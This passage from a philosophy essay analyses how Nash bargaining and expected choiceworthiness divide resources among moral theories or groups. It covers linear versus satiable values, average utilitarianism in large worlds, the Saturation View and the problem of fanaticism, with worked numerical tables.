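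This difference largely determines how much a theory or group gets if it has little bargaining weight and an unlimited use for resources. Under the Nash rule, it can get nearly everything or nearly nothing, depending on its rivals' appetites and on the disagreement point. The divisions below are original calculations with invented numbers, not results from the bargaining literature. They apply equally to theories weighted by credence and groups weighted by power.

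### Dividing one unit

Suppose the parties divide one unit of resources and each cares only about its own share. If they reach no deal, they all get nothing and score zero. A party with share xᵢ scores xᵢ^aᵢ, where the exponent aᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and measures the party's appetite. An exponent of 1 makes the score linear in the share. With an exponent of 0.01, doubling a party's share raises its score by only 0.7 per cent, and a party with a millionth of all resources gets 87 per cent of its maximum score.

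In its logarithmic form, the asymmetric Nash rule maximises the sum of pᵢaᵢ log xᵢ over the parties, where pᵢ is a party's bargaining weight. At the best division, moving a sliver of resources from one party to another cannot raise the sum, so pᵢaᵢ/xᵢ must be the same for everyone. Each party's share is therefore

xᵢ = pᵢaᵢ / (p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + …)

Lloyd's risk-averse health theory is a special case, with an exponent of 0.5 and a share of 0.3/0.7, or 43 per cent.

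Suppose a linear theory has 1 per cent credence, and a rival theory has 99 per cent credence and an exponent of 0.01. Weight times appetite is 0.01 for the linear theory and 0.0099 for its rival, so the linear theory gets slightly more than half the resources. Whether it has dominated depends on whether one measures resources or scores. It has fifty times the resources its credence would suggest, but it reaches only half of its best possible score, while its rival reaches 99.3 per cent.

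MEC could give almost any answer here, depending on how units on the two theories are compared. If the best possible score on each theory counts as 1, the linear theory gets about 1 per cent of the resources. If a unit on the linear theory counts for twice as much, that theory's share rises to 51 per cent, and if it counts for ten times as much, to 90 per cent. The Nash rule gives the linear theory half in all three cases.

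### Two linear theories and one that needs very little

A theory with a small exponent always gains something from more resources, but some values may stop gaining beyond a certain point. Suppose a theory's score rises in proportion to its resources until it has a millionth of the total, and then stays flat. If this theory has 99 per cent credence and its only rival is linear, the Nash rule gives it its millionth and gives the rival everything else. In this pure version of the Milky Way deal, the linear theory gets almost the whole universe on 1 per cent credence, and neither theory loses anything.

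The linear theory does much worse if it has a linear competitor that wants the same resources for something incompatible.

| Theory | Credence | Share of resources | Share of its best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satiable | 90% | One millionth | 100% |
| Larger linear theory | 9% | About 90% | About 90% |
| Smaller linear theory | 1% | About 10% | About 10% |

The smaller linear theory gets a share ten times its credence, but this is still only a tenth of what it could use. The satiable theory gains almost nothing from its high credence and would do just as well with a credence of one in ten thousand. Below its cutoff it behaves like a linear theory, so the formula would give it a share equal to its credence, which is enough to satisfy it fully whenever that credence is at least a millionth.

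Adding more satiable theories barely changes what the linear theories get, as long as the satiable theories' combined needs are small. The linear theories divide what remains in proportion to their credences, so each gets a share equal to its credence divided by the total credence in linear theories. A large satiable majority therefore does little to reduce a small linear theory's share, which depends mainly on the total credence in the other linear theories.

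### What a hybrid good adds

So far, each linear theory has assigned no value to the other's projects. Now suppose a hybrid good gives each theory a fraction *h* of the value that the same resources would yield in its own favourite use. Without the satiable theory, let the smaller linear theory have credence *p* and the larger 1 − *p*.

If a fraction *t* of the resources goes to the hybrid and the rest goes to the larger theory's preferred use, the smaller theory scores *th* and the larger scores 1 − *t*(1 − *h*). If neither theory gets any resources when bargaining fails, the Nash rule sets *t* at *p*/(1 − *h*), as long as *h* is above one half and *p* is at most 1 − *h*. The smaller theory then scores *ph*/(1 − *h*). The table shows the result for a theory with 1 per cent credence.

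| Quality of the hybrid (*h*) | Resources in the hybrid | Smaller theory's score | Larger theory's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.5% | 1.5% | 99% |
| 0.75 | 4% | 3% | 99% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 9% | 99% |
| 0.95 | 20% | 19% | 99% |
| 0.99 | 100% | 99% | 99% |

The larger theory gets 99 per cent of its best score in every row, the same as it would without a hybrid, so the whole benefit goes to the smaller theory. As the hybrid improves, more matter can be converted for the same 1 per cent loss to the larger theory.

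A hybrid must be extremely good to rescue a theory with 1 per cent credence, and there is some reason to doubt that hybrids between linear values will be that good. MacAskill argues that the value of different uses of matter is probably fat-tailed, meaning that the best uses are far better than almost all the others. One piece of evidence is a survey in which more than half of respondents rated the most intense experience of their lives as at least twice as intense as the second most intense. If a hybrid provided only the second-best experience on some view, a two-to-one ratio would put *h* at one half, and the hybrid would be no better than a simple division. But the survey concerns human memories of human experiences, so it is weak evidence about what an advanced civilisation could build.

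### When each theory owns a share

If the three theories instead start from credence-sized shares, as in the moral marketplace, the satiable theory has 90 per cent of the resources and needs only a millionth. No deal can improve its score, so the Nash product is zero for every division. As in Nets or Wheels, the rule therefore does not determine who should get the surplus, but here the surplus is almost nine tenths of the universe.

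There are several ways to fill the gap. If theories trade only when both gain, the satiable theory keeps its 90 per cent, even though leaving it idle has no value on any theory. Another option is to set aside the millionth for the satiable theory and let the two linear theories bargain over the rest, starting from the shares they already own. They divide the surplus nine to one if credences are used as exponents, but equally in the version by Kaczmarek and colleagues, which has no exponents and leaves the smaller theory with 46 per cent of everything.

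The difficulty also goes away if the alternative to a deal is a winner-take-all lottery. The satiable theory then has a 10 per cent chance of getting nothing, so it gains from a deal that guarantees its millionth.

| Disagreement point and rule | Satiable theory (90%) | Larger linear theory (9%) | Smaller linear theory (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No resources | One millionth | 90% | 10% |
| Lottery, with exponents | One millionth | 90% | 10% |
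| Ownership, trade only if both gain | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Ownership, surplus bargained over with exponents | One millionth | 90% | 10% |
| Ownership, surplus bargained over without exponents | One millionth | 54% | 46% |

The two rows where the satiable theory gives up its surplus under ownership are fragile, because they require it to place no value at all on resources beyond its millionth. If it values them even slightly, like the theory with an exponent of 0.01, no deal benefits all three theories, because the linear theories have only resources to offer and gain only by receiving more of them. The satiable theory then keeps 90 per cent for a tiny improvement. In the earlier two-theory case, moving from no resources to ownership cuts the linear theory's share from half to 1 per cent.

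Ownership also makes hybrids less helpful to a small theory. With *h* at 0.9 and a credence of 1 per cent, the smaller theory scores 9 per cent if the disagreement point is no resources. If each theory instead starts out owning its credence share, the smaller theory scores about 1.1 per cent with credences as exponents and 5 per cent without them. The larger theory now gets part of the benefit, because it could keep its 99 per cent without a deal.

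Groups of people may have more room to bargain than theories do, since a nearly satiated group could trade its distant galaxies for resources closer to home. Such trades are impossible in the calculation because every unit of resources is equally good.

### The correct view and its linear rivals

Forethought's rough guess is that if 1 in *N* people have altruistic preferences when the bargaining takes place, altruists will make up about 10 in *N* of the people whose preferences are approximately linear. Forethought expects the higher share because values on a cosmic scale are very unusual today and altruists are unusually likely to hold them.

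If all the altruists have linear preferences, the guess implies that one person in ten has linear preferences of some kind. The three-theory example assumed the same proportion, since its two linear theories had a combined credence of 10 per cent. Because both figures are assumptions, their agreement is no evidence for either. The calculation adds the general rule that the multiplier is one divided by the share of the population with linear preferences. If half of all people had such preferences, the multiplier would be two.

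The guessed tenfold gain is also less encouraging than it sounds. If the correct view is linear, power is evenly spread, and there are no hybrids, a mostly-great future requires supporters of the correct view to make up at least half of the people with linear preferences. With a multiplier of ten, they would need to be one in twenty of the whole population. If they were one in a million, the smallest minority that Forethought considers, they would get a hundred-thousandth of the resources.

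A hybrid with *h* at 0.9 would lower the requirement from one in twenty to about one in 180 if the disagreement point were no resources and everyone else with linear preferences shared a single rival value. But they seem more likely to have many different values, each needing its own hybrid. The altruists might also disagree among themselves. Forethought notes that the estimate would describe supporters of one correct view only if the altruists largely converged after reflection.

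### Which values are linear

Total utilitarianism is the standard example of a linear value. On this view, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only about one 20-billionth of the possible value if everyone else used their galaxies for nothing of value. MacAskill defines linear views more broadly as those on which each parcel of resources contributes to the total independently of the others, at large enough scales.

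MacAskill raises the possibility that even a total utilitarian might have a limited appetite for resources in practice, but leaves it for future work. Such a utilitarian might care most about the chance of producing infinite value, or about trading with distant civilisations or with beings who are simulating our universe. She would pursue the most promising option first, and each later one would be less likely to succeed. MacAskill doubts that this argument is conclusive, because someone who can already produce infinite value may still want to produce more of it.

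MacAskill argues that most theories with a ceiling on value are not satiable. If the ceiling applies to the value of the universe as a whole, and the universe contains a vast number of alien civilisations, then everything our descendants do will change the total only slightly. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, so under such a theory value is approximately linear in the resources we control.

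A theory that puts a ceiling on the value of the *difference* our civilisation makes could set it low enough to reach. But such a theory can prefer one option to another that has at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total value and a better chance of reaching some. It may also be harder to satisfy than it looks. Suppose the theory counts goods and bads separately and treats them symmetrically, and that a good society around one star is more than halfway to the ceiling. If our descendants filled all 10²² reachable stars and one part in 10²² of what they made was bad, the bads would amount to a whole star system and cancel more than half of the achievable value.

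Supporters of a theory like that need few resources themselves but care about what every other party does with theirs. The share formula doesn't apply to them because it assumes that each party cares only about its own share. In a bargain, they would have to offer the other parties something in return for a guarantee about how those parties use their resources.

### Average views in a large universe

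Something similar happens to theories with no obvious connection to cosmic scale. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas 2020) studies theories on which the value of a world is not a sum of contributions from each individual. The best known is average utilitarianism, on which a world's value is the average welfare of everyone in it.

Their argument depends on the background population, the individuals who will have existed whatever we choose. Suppose there are *Z* of them with an average welfare of *c*, and we add *n* people with welfare *w*. The average rises by *n*(*w* − *c*)/(*Z* + *n*). When *Z* is much larger than *n*, this is very close to *n*(*w* − *c*)/*Z*, so adding twice as many people changes the average by about twice as much. Average utilitarianism then agrees with a critical-level view, which adds up how far each person's welfare exceeds some fixed level,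 here the background average.

Tarsney and Thomas prove similar results for several other families. Some egalitarian theories, for instance, come to resemble prioritarianism. Exceptions include a theory that gives people less weight the better off they are relative to others. With a large enough background population, it can imply that adding excellent lives makes the world worse.

One illustration compares creating 10¹⁷ future people at welfare 2 with raising the welfare of 10¹⁰ present people from 1 to 1.5. For an average utilitarian, creating the future people is about twice as valuable if there is no background population, about 4,000 times as valuable if there are 10¹³ background individuals at an average welfare of zero, and about 40 million times as valuable if there are 10²⁰. The last figure is within about 0.1 per cent of what the critical-level view implies.

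Past animals could easily provide a background of that kind. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs went extinct, and about 5 × 10²⁰ vertebrates in the past 500 million years. Even counting only mammals, weighted by lifespan and number of cortical neurons, the total is equivalent to more than 10¹³ humans.

That is enough to make an average utilitarian care a lot about human extinction, but it may not be enough to make her value cosmic resources linearly. For that, the background population has to be large compared with the whole population our descendants could create. Tarsney and Thomas quote Bostrom's estimate of at least 10³² century-long human lives if we settle the stars. The number of vertebrates that have ever lived is negligible by comparison.

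Suppose an average utilitarian bargains with someone who wants as many paperclips as possible. They have equal bargaining weights, and neither gets any resources if they fail to agree. Paperclips have no welfare, so they don't affect the average. Let *m* be the size of the background population divided by the largest population our descendants could create, and suppose the background population has an average welfare of zero. With a share *x* of the resources, the average utilitarian then gains in proportion to *x*/(*x* + *m*). (One simple way of capping the value of the universe gives a curve of the same shape.)

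| Background relative to our potential population (*m*) | Average utilitarian's share | Each side's score as a share of its best |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻¹² (all past vertebrates) | 0.0002% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.01 | 9% | 91% |
| 1 | 41% | 59% |
| 1,000 (a thousand civilisations like ours) | 50% | 50% |

If past animals are the only background population, both sides get nearly everything they want. If there are a thousand other civilisations as large as ours might become, an assumption Tarsney and Thomas use in an illustration, the two sides split the resources evenly and each is half satisfied. Learning about distant aliens therefore removes almost all the gains from compromise, even though nothing on Earth has changed and the average utilitarian has the same values.

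An average utilitarian could resist this by counting only the individuals who might exist in her causal future, which would exclude most aliens and everyone in the past. Tarsney and Thomas reply that this restriction gives up the appealing idea that one should make the world as a whole better, and that it can set people with identical values against each other. In their example, an agent creates someone with welfare −1 instead of someone with welfare 0, because the unhappy person will still be alive when a second agent chooses and will change which option that agent thinks best. Both agents would have preferred an outcome without the unhappy person.

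Their third reply is that most choices have little effect on the animals that will live in the next century, perhaps 10¹⁶ vertebrates, so a large background remains even inside the causal future. This reply works for choices about extinction but not for cosmic resources, because 10¹⁶ is far too small compared with 10³². Someone who accepts the restriction despite the first two objections can therefore be an average utilitarian with a very small appetite for resources.

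### The Saturation View

A newer theory has a ceiling for a different reason. In *The Saturation View* (2026), a Forethought draft from joint work with Tarsney, MacAskill observes that on most theories the best use of a fixed stock of resources is to find the most efficient kind of happy life and copy it as many times as possible. He finds that future impoverished and proposes that variety is valuable in itself.

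The view treats possible experiences as points in a landscape, with similar experiences close together. Each good experience adds light to its own point and the area nearby. The brighter an area is, the less each further experience there adds, and its brightness cannot exceed a fixed limit. The value of a world is the total brightness of the landscape, minus the equivalent for bad experiences. In a toy version with nine regions, a world made of copies of one experience is always worth less than 6, while a varied world can approach 9.

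In the draft's preferred version, the Saturation View stays close to linear until there are enormous numbers of near-copies, even though its upper limit on total value can make it seem satiable. In *The Saturation View*, a set of replies to readers, MacAskill stresses that a second copy of an excellent life adds almost as much value as the first. With one of the suggested curves, value is still proportional to within about one part in 10,000 when an area of the landscape of possible experiences is halfway to its limit. Each experience also covers only a tiny part of that landscape, so approaching the upper limit on total value takes a huge variety of experiences as well as a huge number.

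Nobody knows whether our descendants could get near the theory's ceiling. The draft mentions trillions of trillions of kinds of experience and, as an example, trillions of trillions of trillions of copies of each to get halfway, which makes 10⁶⁰ experiences. Bostrom's estimate for simulated lives, also quoted by Tarsney and Thomas, is at least 10⁵² lives of a century each, or about 3 × 10⁶¹ experiences if each lasts a second. On those figures, about 3 per cent of cosmic resources would take the theory halfway. If it needed a thousand times as many copies, all the resources within reach would take it only a small part of the way, and it would behave like a linear theory in a bargain.

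Supporters of the Saturation View might be easier to bargain with than total utilitarians in one respect. If ten groups each fill their galaxies with a different kind of happy life, these supporters see value in all ten, and more than if every group had chosen the same kind. MacAskill suggests that variety could be a moral public good, which many groups would contribute a little to promote if the others did too. But he also thinks that few futures would achieve most of the possible value. Even a future full of joyful and diverse lives could achieve only a small fraction of it if all of those lives were recognisably human in origin.

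One reader objected that in an infinite and sufficiently varied universe, every kind of experience may already exist infinitely many times, so the whole landscape is already as bright as it can be. Nothing we do would then add value, and the theory would gain nothing from any deal. The Nash product would again be zero for every option. The draft's preferred answer is to allow infinitely small improvements, so that one more good life always makes the world slightly better. Since the Nash rule ignores the scale of each theory's scores, extending it to such numbers would presumably give these infinitely small gains as much weight in the bargain as rival theories' ordinary ones.

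### Wealth and reflection

People's own preferences may also become more linear as they get richer. Suppose a woman's satisfaction from spending on herself rises with the logarithm of the amount, and she also has a weak linear preference for some larger cause. She values another dollar for herself more than a dollar for the cause until she has spent $1 million on herself. With an income of $50,000, she gives nothing. With $10 million to spend, she gives 90 per cent to the cause, and with $1 billion, 99.9 per cent.

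Forethought expects people to be millions or even billions of times richer after advanced AI than they are today, and thinks that most cosmic resources will go towards satisfying whichever preferences have the most slowly diminishing returns. Those preferences need not be altruistic, since some people may want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want to own galaxies as collector's items.

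Forethought treats giving by today's billionaires as a weak sign that greater wealth will not make people much more altruistic. Billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would yield roughly $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent real return, and they give away around $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income. These figures are even weaker evidence about whether people's preferences will be linear, since a billionaire who keeps accumulating money may have a linear preference for something other than charity.

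Reflection could push in the same direction. Forethought thinks it plausible that people who reason with the help of superintelligent advisers will be much more likely to adopt linear values that give the distant future full weight. People with such values may also save more and so gradually come to own a larger share of the world's wealth. But Forethought suspects that many people have little interest in acting on what they would believe after long reflection, and some may keep their satiable values.

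If linear preferences spread, a small linear group loses most of the advantage it had over a satiable majority. In the three-party example, with no resources as the disagreement point, the smallest group's share falls from 10 per cent to 1.8 per cent if half of the 90 per cent adopt a new linear value incompatible with the other two. If all of them adopt it, the share falls to 1 per cent, the group's original weight.

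## High stakes and low credence

In the last section, a theory with 1 per cent credence could get half the universe because its rival gained so little from extra resources. A theory with little credence can also prevail because an enormous amount is at stake if it is true. Multiplying all of a theory's scores by a million raises its stakes, but doubling its resources still improves its score by the same proportion. The change therefore affects the allocation under MEC but not under the Nash rule. Lowering a theory's exponent from 1 to 0.01 greatly reduces the proportional gain from extra resources, which strongly affects the Nash allocation.

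The stakes under a moral theory can be high or low regardless of how many resources it calls for. An absolute ban on lying gives no reason to acquire galaxies, even though breaking it may be infinitely bad. Someone who mildly prefers more paperclips to fewer, without limit, would want as many resources as possible, even though the stakes are low.

### Insects and future people

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate fanaticism with Heiyau, who is sympathetic to the view that species doesn't matter morally but is almost sure that insects are not sentient. She reads that about 10¹⁹ insects are alive, roughly a billion for every human. If her credence that they are sentient is one in a million, the expected number of sentient insects is 10¹³, more than a thousand times the human population. If an insect's suffering would matter as much as a person's and be as easy to relieve, MEC implies that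 she should help insects. She devotes almost all her time, money and energy to a project she is almost sure is worthless.

A more systematic result concerns population ethics. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, apply MEC to theories about which outcomes are better, including the Total View, on which the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. They consider adding one extra person, helping present people at some risk of human extinction, and making sacrifices now to found civilisations on other planets. As the populations involved grow, the option with the highest expected value is eventually the one the Total View favours, even if the agent has very little credence in that view and most of her other theories disagree. (Strictly, the winner may be a critical-level view instead of the Total View itself.)

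Suppose a policy would give each of 8 billion living people one unit of wellbeing, but would raise the chance that humanity dies out after them by one in a million. An agent has 99 per cent credence in a view on which only present people count and 1 per cent in the Total View. A unit of wellbeing for a present person is worth the same on both views. If each future person would have 100 units, the policy's expected loss is 0.01 × 0.000001 × 100, or a millionth of a unit, for each potential future person. She should therefore reject the policy if the future would contain more than 8 × 10¹⁵ people. If it would contain 10³² people, Bostrom's figure for a civilisation that settles the stars, she should reject the policy unless her credence in the Total View is below about one in 10¹⁸.

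Greaves and Ord think it very plausible that real populations are large enough for this to matter, though their estimate depends on how one compares the theories. They don't claim that the Total View always wins, since other theories sometimes have more at stake. They acknowledge that MEC leads to versions of the Repugnant Conclusion, Derek Parfit's name for the claim that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than billions of very happy people. Greaves and Ord have some sympathy with readers who will take all this as a reason to reject MEC.

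The objection to MEC can be set out as follows.

1. Stakes are comparable across theories, and some theories with tiny credence have vastly higher stakes than their rivals.
2. An agent should choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness.
3. So a theory with tiny credence should sometimes decide what she does.
4. That verdict is unacceptable.

The third claim follows from the first two, so anyone who accepts the fourth has to give up one of the first two. A defender of MEC has to reject the fourth.

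### Whether stakes are comparable

Kira's dinner showed that rescaling one theory can change MEC's verdict, and there is often more than one natural way to set the scale. MacAskill and colleagues suppose that total and average utilitarianism agree about the value of wellbeing in a world with one person. Total utilitarianism then determines MEC's verdict on nearly every population question in a world of billions. If the two theories instead agree about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people, average utilitarianism determines nearly every verdict. Which theory has higher stakes therefore depends on the population size at which the agent assumes they agree.

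Some comparisons between moral theories may still be meaningful. The view that only present people count and the Total View seem to agree about what wellbeing is worth and to disagree only about whose counts. Comparing them in the extinction case therefore looks reasonable, and one reasonable comparison is enough to produce fanaticism.

MacAskill and colleagues' account of comparisons between theories makes it harder to stop low-credence, high-stakes theories from dominating an agent's decisions. They hold that two theories can rank every option and gamble identically while one assigns a million times more importance to everything. If an agent has 99.9 per cent credence in the ordinary version of a theory and 0.1 per cent in the amplified one, the amplified version contributes about 1,000 times as much to her calculation. To prevent this, her credences in amplified versions would have to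 fall faster than the amplification rises, and it isn't obvious what evidence she could use to decide how fast.

When the stakes are infinite, MEC doesn't rank the options. In another of their cases, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie, and has a tiny credence in an absolutist theory on which lying is infinitely wrong. If this were the only theory with infinite stakes in which he had any credence, MEC would forbid the lie. But for each option, Doug should have some credence in a theory on which it is infinitely wrong and some in a theory on which it is infinitely right, so the expected choiceworthiness of both options is undefined.

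MacAskill and colleagues mainly reply that uncertainty about facts raises the same problem, since nobody should be certain that there is no infinitely good heaven. They expect whatever solves the problem for factual uncertainty to solve it for moral uncertainty too. They add that Doug might instead compare the theories by assuming that they agree about how bad lying is, which makes saving lives infinitely important on a version of utilitarianism. On their figures, he should lie if his credence in that version is at least a ninety-ninth of his credence in absolutism. This gives the intuitive answer, but only because one extreme theory happens to outweigh another.

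### Why rescaling does not help in a bargain

The Nash rule avoids the first premise because rescaling a theory's scores never changes which option wins. Kaczmarek and colleagues apply this to a donor who is very confident that she should save a child's life by giving to the Against Malaria Foundation. She has almost no faith in a religion according to which saving a soul from hell is astronomically more valuable than saving a life. Suppose she has $1,000 to give, her credence in the religion is one in a million, and a soul is worth a billion lives. Under MEC, she should fund conversions. In the marketplace, the religious theory gets a tenth of a cent, and it would get the same if a soul were worth a trillion lives.

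High stakes therefore don't help the religious theory in a bargain. It could still get most of the money because it can use so much, as in the last section, if a few dollars were enough for her other moral views and the bargain started from no resources.

The protection also depends on treating her doubt as moral. Whether insects are sentient looks like a question of fact, and so does whether hell exists. Suppose Heiyau has 90 per cent credence in a utilitarian theory that counts all sentient beings, and one-in-a-million credence that insects are sentient. If that theory maximises expected value, it ranks insect welfare first because there are so many insects. The theory then bargains for insects with 90 per cent of her resources, and the Nash rule does not prevent this. To avoid this result, she has to treat "insects count" as a separate moral theory with its own tiny credence.

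Bargaining works better when the doubts are purely moral. In another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, a person is almost certain of common-sense morality but has a slight credence that taking a holiday is as bad as walking past a drowning child. Her uncertainty is not about any fact, and a bargain would let her take most of her holidays.

### When the low-credence theory wins anyway

The Nash rule can still select an option that only a low-credence theory favours. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider two options, *a₁*, which the first theory prefers, and *a₂*, which the second prefers, together with any lottery between them. If *d* is the disagreement point, the rule selects *a₂* for certain when

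p₂/p₁ > [(u₁(a₁) − u₁(a₂)) / (u₁(a₂) − u₁(d))] × [(u₂(a₂) − u₂(d)) / (u₂(a₂) − u₂(a₁))]

The first fraction compares what the first theory loses by conceding *a₂* with what it still gains by avoiding disagreement, so it is small if disagreement would be terrible for that theory. The second fraction is near 1 if, for the second theory, disagreement is only slightly worse than *a₁*.

Suppose the first theory has credence 0.99 and scores an ordinary charity at 1 and an insect charity at 0. The second has credence 0.01 and reverses the scores. If the disagreement point is (−100, 0), the left-hand side is 0.01/0.99, or about 0.0101, which exceeds the right-hand side of 1/100 × 1 = 0.01, so all the money goes to the insect charity. With less extreme disagreement points, the insect charity gets only part of the budget.

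| Disagreement point (ordinary theory, insect theory) | Share for insects |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1% |
| (−10, 0) | 11% |
| (−50, 0) | 51% |
| (−100, 0) | 100% |
| (−100, −0.5) | 52% |
| (−100, −2) | 0% |

The last two rows show how one-sided the disaster has to be. If disagreement is also a loss for the insect theory, twice as large as what is at stake between the charities, the ordinary theory gets everything.

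Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say it is unclear whether their condition holds in the real cases that worry people, because the disagreement point is itself unclear. But a disagreement point that seems harmless can satisfy the condition. The one they recommended is each theory's worst score among the options on the Pareto frontier. Suppose the agent could also sabotage a pesticide factory, which scores −100 on the ordinary theory, because people would go hungry, and 1.01 on the insect theory. Since no other option is as good for insects, sabotage is on the frontier, and the disagreement point falls from (0, 0) to (−100, 0). The insect charity then gets the whole budget instead of 1 per cent, even though the bargain gives sabotage no chance of being chosen. Under the random dictator point, the charity's share would rise only to about 2 per cent.

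A theory with low credence can therefore gain a great deal by slightly preferring something monstrous. This resembles the blackmail that Bostrom and Ord wanted to keep out of the moral parliament. Such leverage is real between groups, since a group with a hundredth of the bargaining weight could get its way if a breakdown would devastate the other side without harming the group itself. But no breakdown will happen between theories, and it is hard to see why an imaginary one should determine how the budget is spent.

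### Putting theories on equal scales

An agent can also keep MEC's averaging but rescale each theory first. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed giving every theory the same range between its worst and best options. MacAskill and colleagues want equally credible theories to have "equal say", and prefer to equalise the variance, the average squared distance of a theory's scores from their mean. They use this method only for theories whose stakes are not comparable.

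Both methods, like the Nash rule, cancel any rescaling. Resistance to inflated stakes is therefore no reason to prefer bargaining to normalised MEC, the rival that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt take most seriously.

Range normalisation can also produce fanaticism. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Sophie, who has 1 per cent credence in an absolutist theory and 99 per cent in a utilitarian theory with limits. On the utilitarian theory, the best possible act saves 10 billion lives and the worst forces 10 billion people to live in agony. The absolutist theory classes nearly all acts as either permissible or absolutely wrong. If the two theories' ranges across all possible acts are set equal, a single lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as forcing 10 billion people to live in agony is on the utilitarian one. Sophie should then refuse to lie to a murderer at the door to save her family, even if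 her credence in absolutism were only 0.000001 per cent. Variance normalisation shrinks the absolutist scale, because that theory puts so many acts at its two extremes.

The effect is more complicated for a theory on which value grows with population. Suppose that one of *n* equally weighted options would create an astronomically large population, and that total utilitarianism scores the others as practically equal by comparison. A rival theory ranks the large population last and spaces its scores evenly from worst to best. The table gives the credence total utilitarianism needs for the large population to beat the rival's favourite option.

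| Number of options (*n*) | Equal range | Equal variance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 50% | 25% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 3.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 0.35% |

Under equal variance, the rarity of such an opportunity matters here, but whether the population is 10²⁰ or 10⁴⁰ does not. A theory whose stakes are concentrated in one option out of a million can win with a third of one per cent credence, though it has almost no influence over the other 999,999 options. Some people will think a concern for enormous numbers ought to work this way. But the result depends on which options the agent includes and how much weight each gets, and MacAskill and colleagues are unsure whether to include all possible options or only those currently available.

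If only two options are available, equalising any measure of spread makes the gap between them the same on every theory that ranks one above the other. The agent therefore does whatever most of her credence favours. This gives a sensible answer in the insect case, but it also ignores stakes in a case where many people want them to count. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe someone with 60 per cent credence that eating meat is fine and 40 per cent that it is as bad as cannibalism. She would only slightly prefer the meat, so it may well be appropriate for her to refrain. But MEC, normalised within that one choice, implies that she should eat it.

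### Removing the extremes

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) keeps the assumption that stakes are comparable but changes the averaging. In its example, a firefighting robot can enter one of two rooms. In the right room, it can see a collapsed person whom it could save. The left room is behind a closed door, and there is a 50 per cent chance that four people are trapped inside. A utilitarian theory scores the left room at −1 and the right at −2. A deontological theory with an especially strong duty to someone in plain danger scores the left at −10,000 and the right at −1,000.

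The robot has 0.99 credence in the utilitarian theory and 0.01 in the deontological one. Under MEC, the left room scores −100.99 and the right −11.98, so the robot goes right, even though the utilitarian theory favors going left.

Szabo and colleagues call a rule *k*-fanatical if, whatever theories and options the agent starts with, someone could add theories with a total credence of at most *k* that completely determine the ranking. The added theories must also disagree with the original ones, since otherwise they would not override anything. They prove that MEC is *k*-fanatical for every *k* between 0 and 0.5. They prove the same of maximin, which picks the option whose lowest score on any theory is highest.

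They propose two alternatives. A trimmed mean sets aside the theories with the most extreme scores for an option, up to a fixed credence *k* at each end, and averages the rest. The highest-median rule compares options by their credence-weighted median score. Trimming prevents fanaticism only up to credence *k*, while the median is never fanatical. Both rules send the robot left if *k* is at least 1 per cent.

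The drawback is that stakes may have no influence. As Szabo and colleagues acknowledge, the median ignores every other theory once one has more than half the credence, however high the stakes are according to the others. Under the median, the uncertain meat-eater would eat meat. Trimming is less drastic but creates a sharp threshold. At 10 per cent trimming, the deontological theory has no influence on the robot if the theory's credence is 10 per cent, but determines what the robot does if it is 11 per cent. Szabo and colleagues suggest looking for a moderate amount of trimming, which would move the threshold but not remove it.

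### In defence of fanaticism

The verdict may be acceptable. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are not sure that fanaticism is a fault, and one of their examples shows why it is hard to condemn all fanaticism. Someone who is almost certain that only consequences matter might still refuse to kill one person for a somewhat greater good, because she has a small credence that killing is gravely wrong. Her refusal looks like ordinary caution, and MEC recommends it for the same reason that it recommends helping insects.

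Beckstead and Thomas (2023) give a more general argument in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. They imagine that you are dying and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every swap looks like a good deal, but after 50,000 of them your ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and you die that night.

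They prove that every theory of how to value gambles has at least one of three unattractive features. A *reckless* theory recommends giving up any sure thing for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough prize. A *timid* theory sometimes lets you refuse an arbitrarily large increase in a prize to avoid a tiny decrease in its probability. The third kind of theory denies that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Someone who rejects recklessness therefore has to refuse one of the devil's swaps or accept that a series of improvements can leave you no better off.

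The bargaining models imply something very like timidity about moral claims. Suppose the devil offers the donor a series of religions, each with ten times as much at stake as the last and 0.999 times the credence. In the marketplace, each religion gets slightly less money than the one before, and no increase in the stakes can make up for even a tiny loss of credence. Anyone who thinks it foolish to turn down the first swap should find this uncomfortable.

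Beckstead and Thomas also find serious problems with recklessness, so their argument does not vindicate MEC. Recklessness conflicts with plausible principles about when one gamble is better than another in every respect, and it ranks any chance of an infinite prize above every finite certainty. Beckstead and Thomas also argue that an agent who handles moral uncertainty by expected utility must be reckless if she has any credence in a reckless theory, even if she is nearly certain of a theory that limits how good an outcome can be. Timidity has problems too, including the implication that what you ought to do can depend on events in remote places and times, which nobody can now affect.

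The fourth premise is therefore weaker than it first appears. Heiyau's choice may be a mistake, but every general rule that would correct it also has implausible implications. The case for resisting fanaticism is stronger when the comparison of stakes is doubtful, as with total and average utilitarianism, than when two theories clearly share a unit.

### Stakes between groups

Suppose two groups are dividing distant galaxies, and one announces that a trillion times as much is at stake on its values as on the other's. If nothing else changes, it gains nothing by saying so. The other group already knows what it wants, and will give something up only to get something it wants more or to avoid something worse. The Nash rule describes this situation well because its result doesn't depend on the scale used to measure each group's stakes.

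A group can show that it cares about the galaxies by offering more for them, but the offer reveals only how much it values them relative to its other aims. A group with a single aim and few resources has nothing more to offer, however much is at stake.

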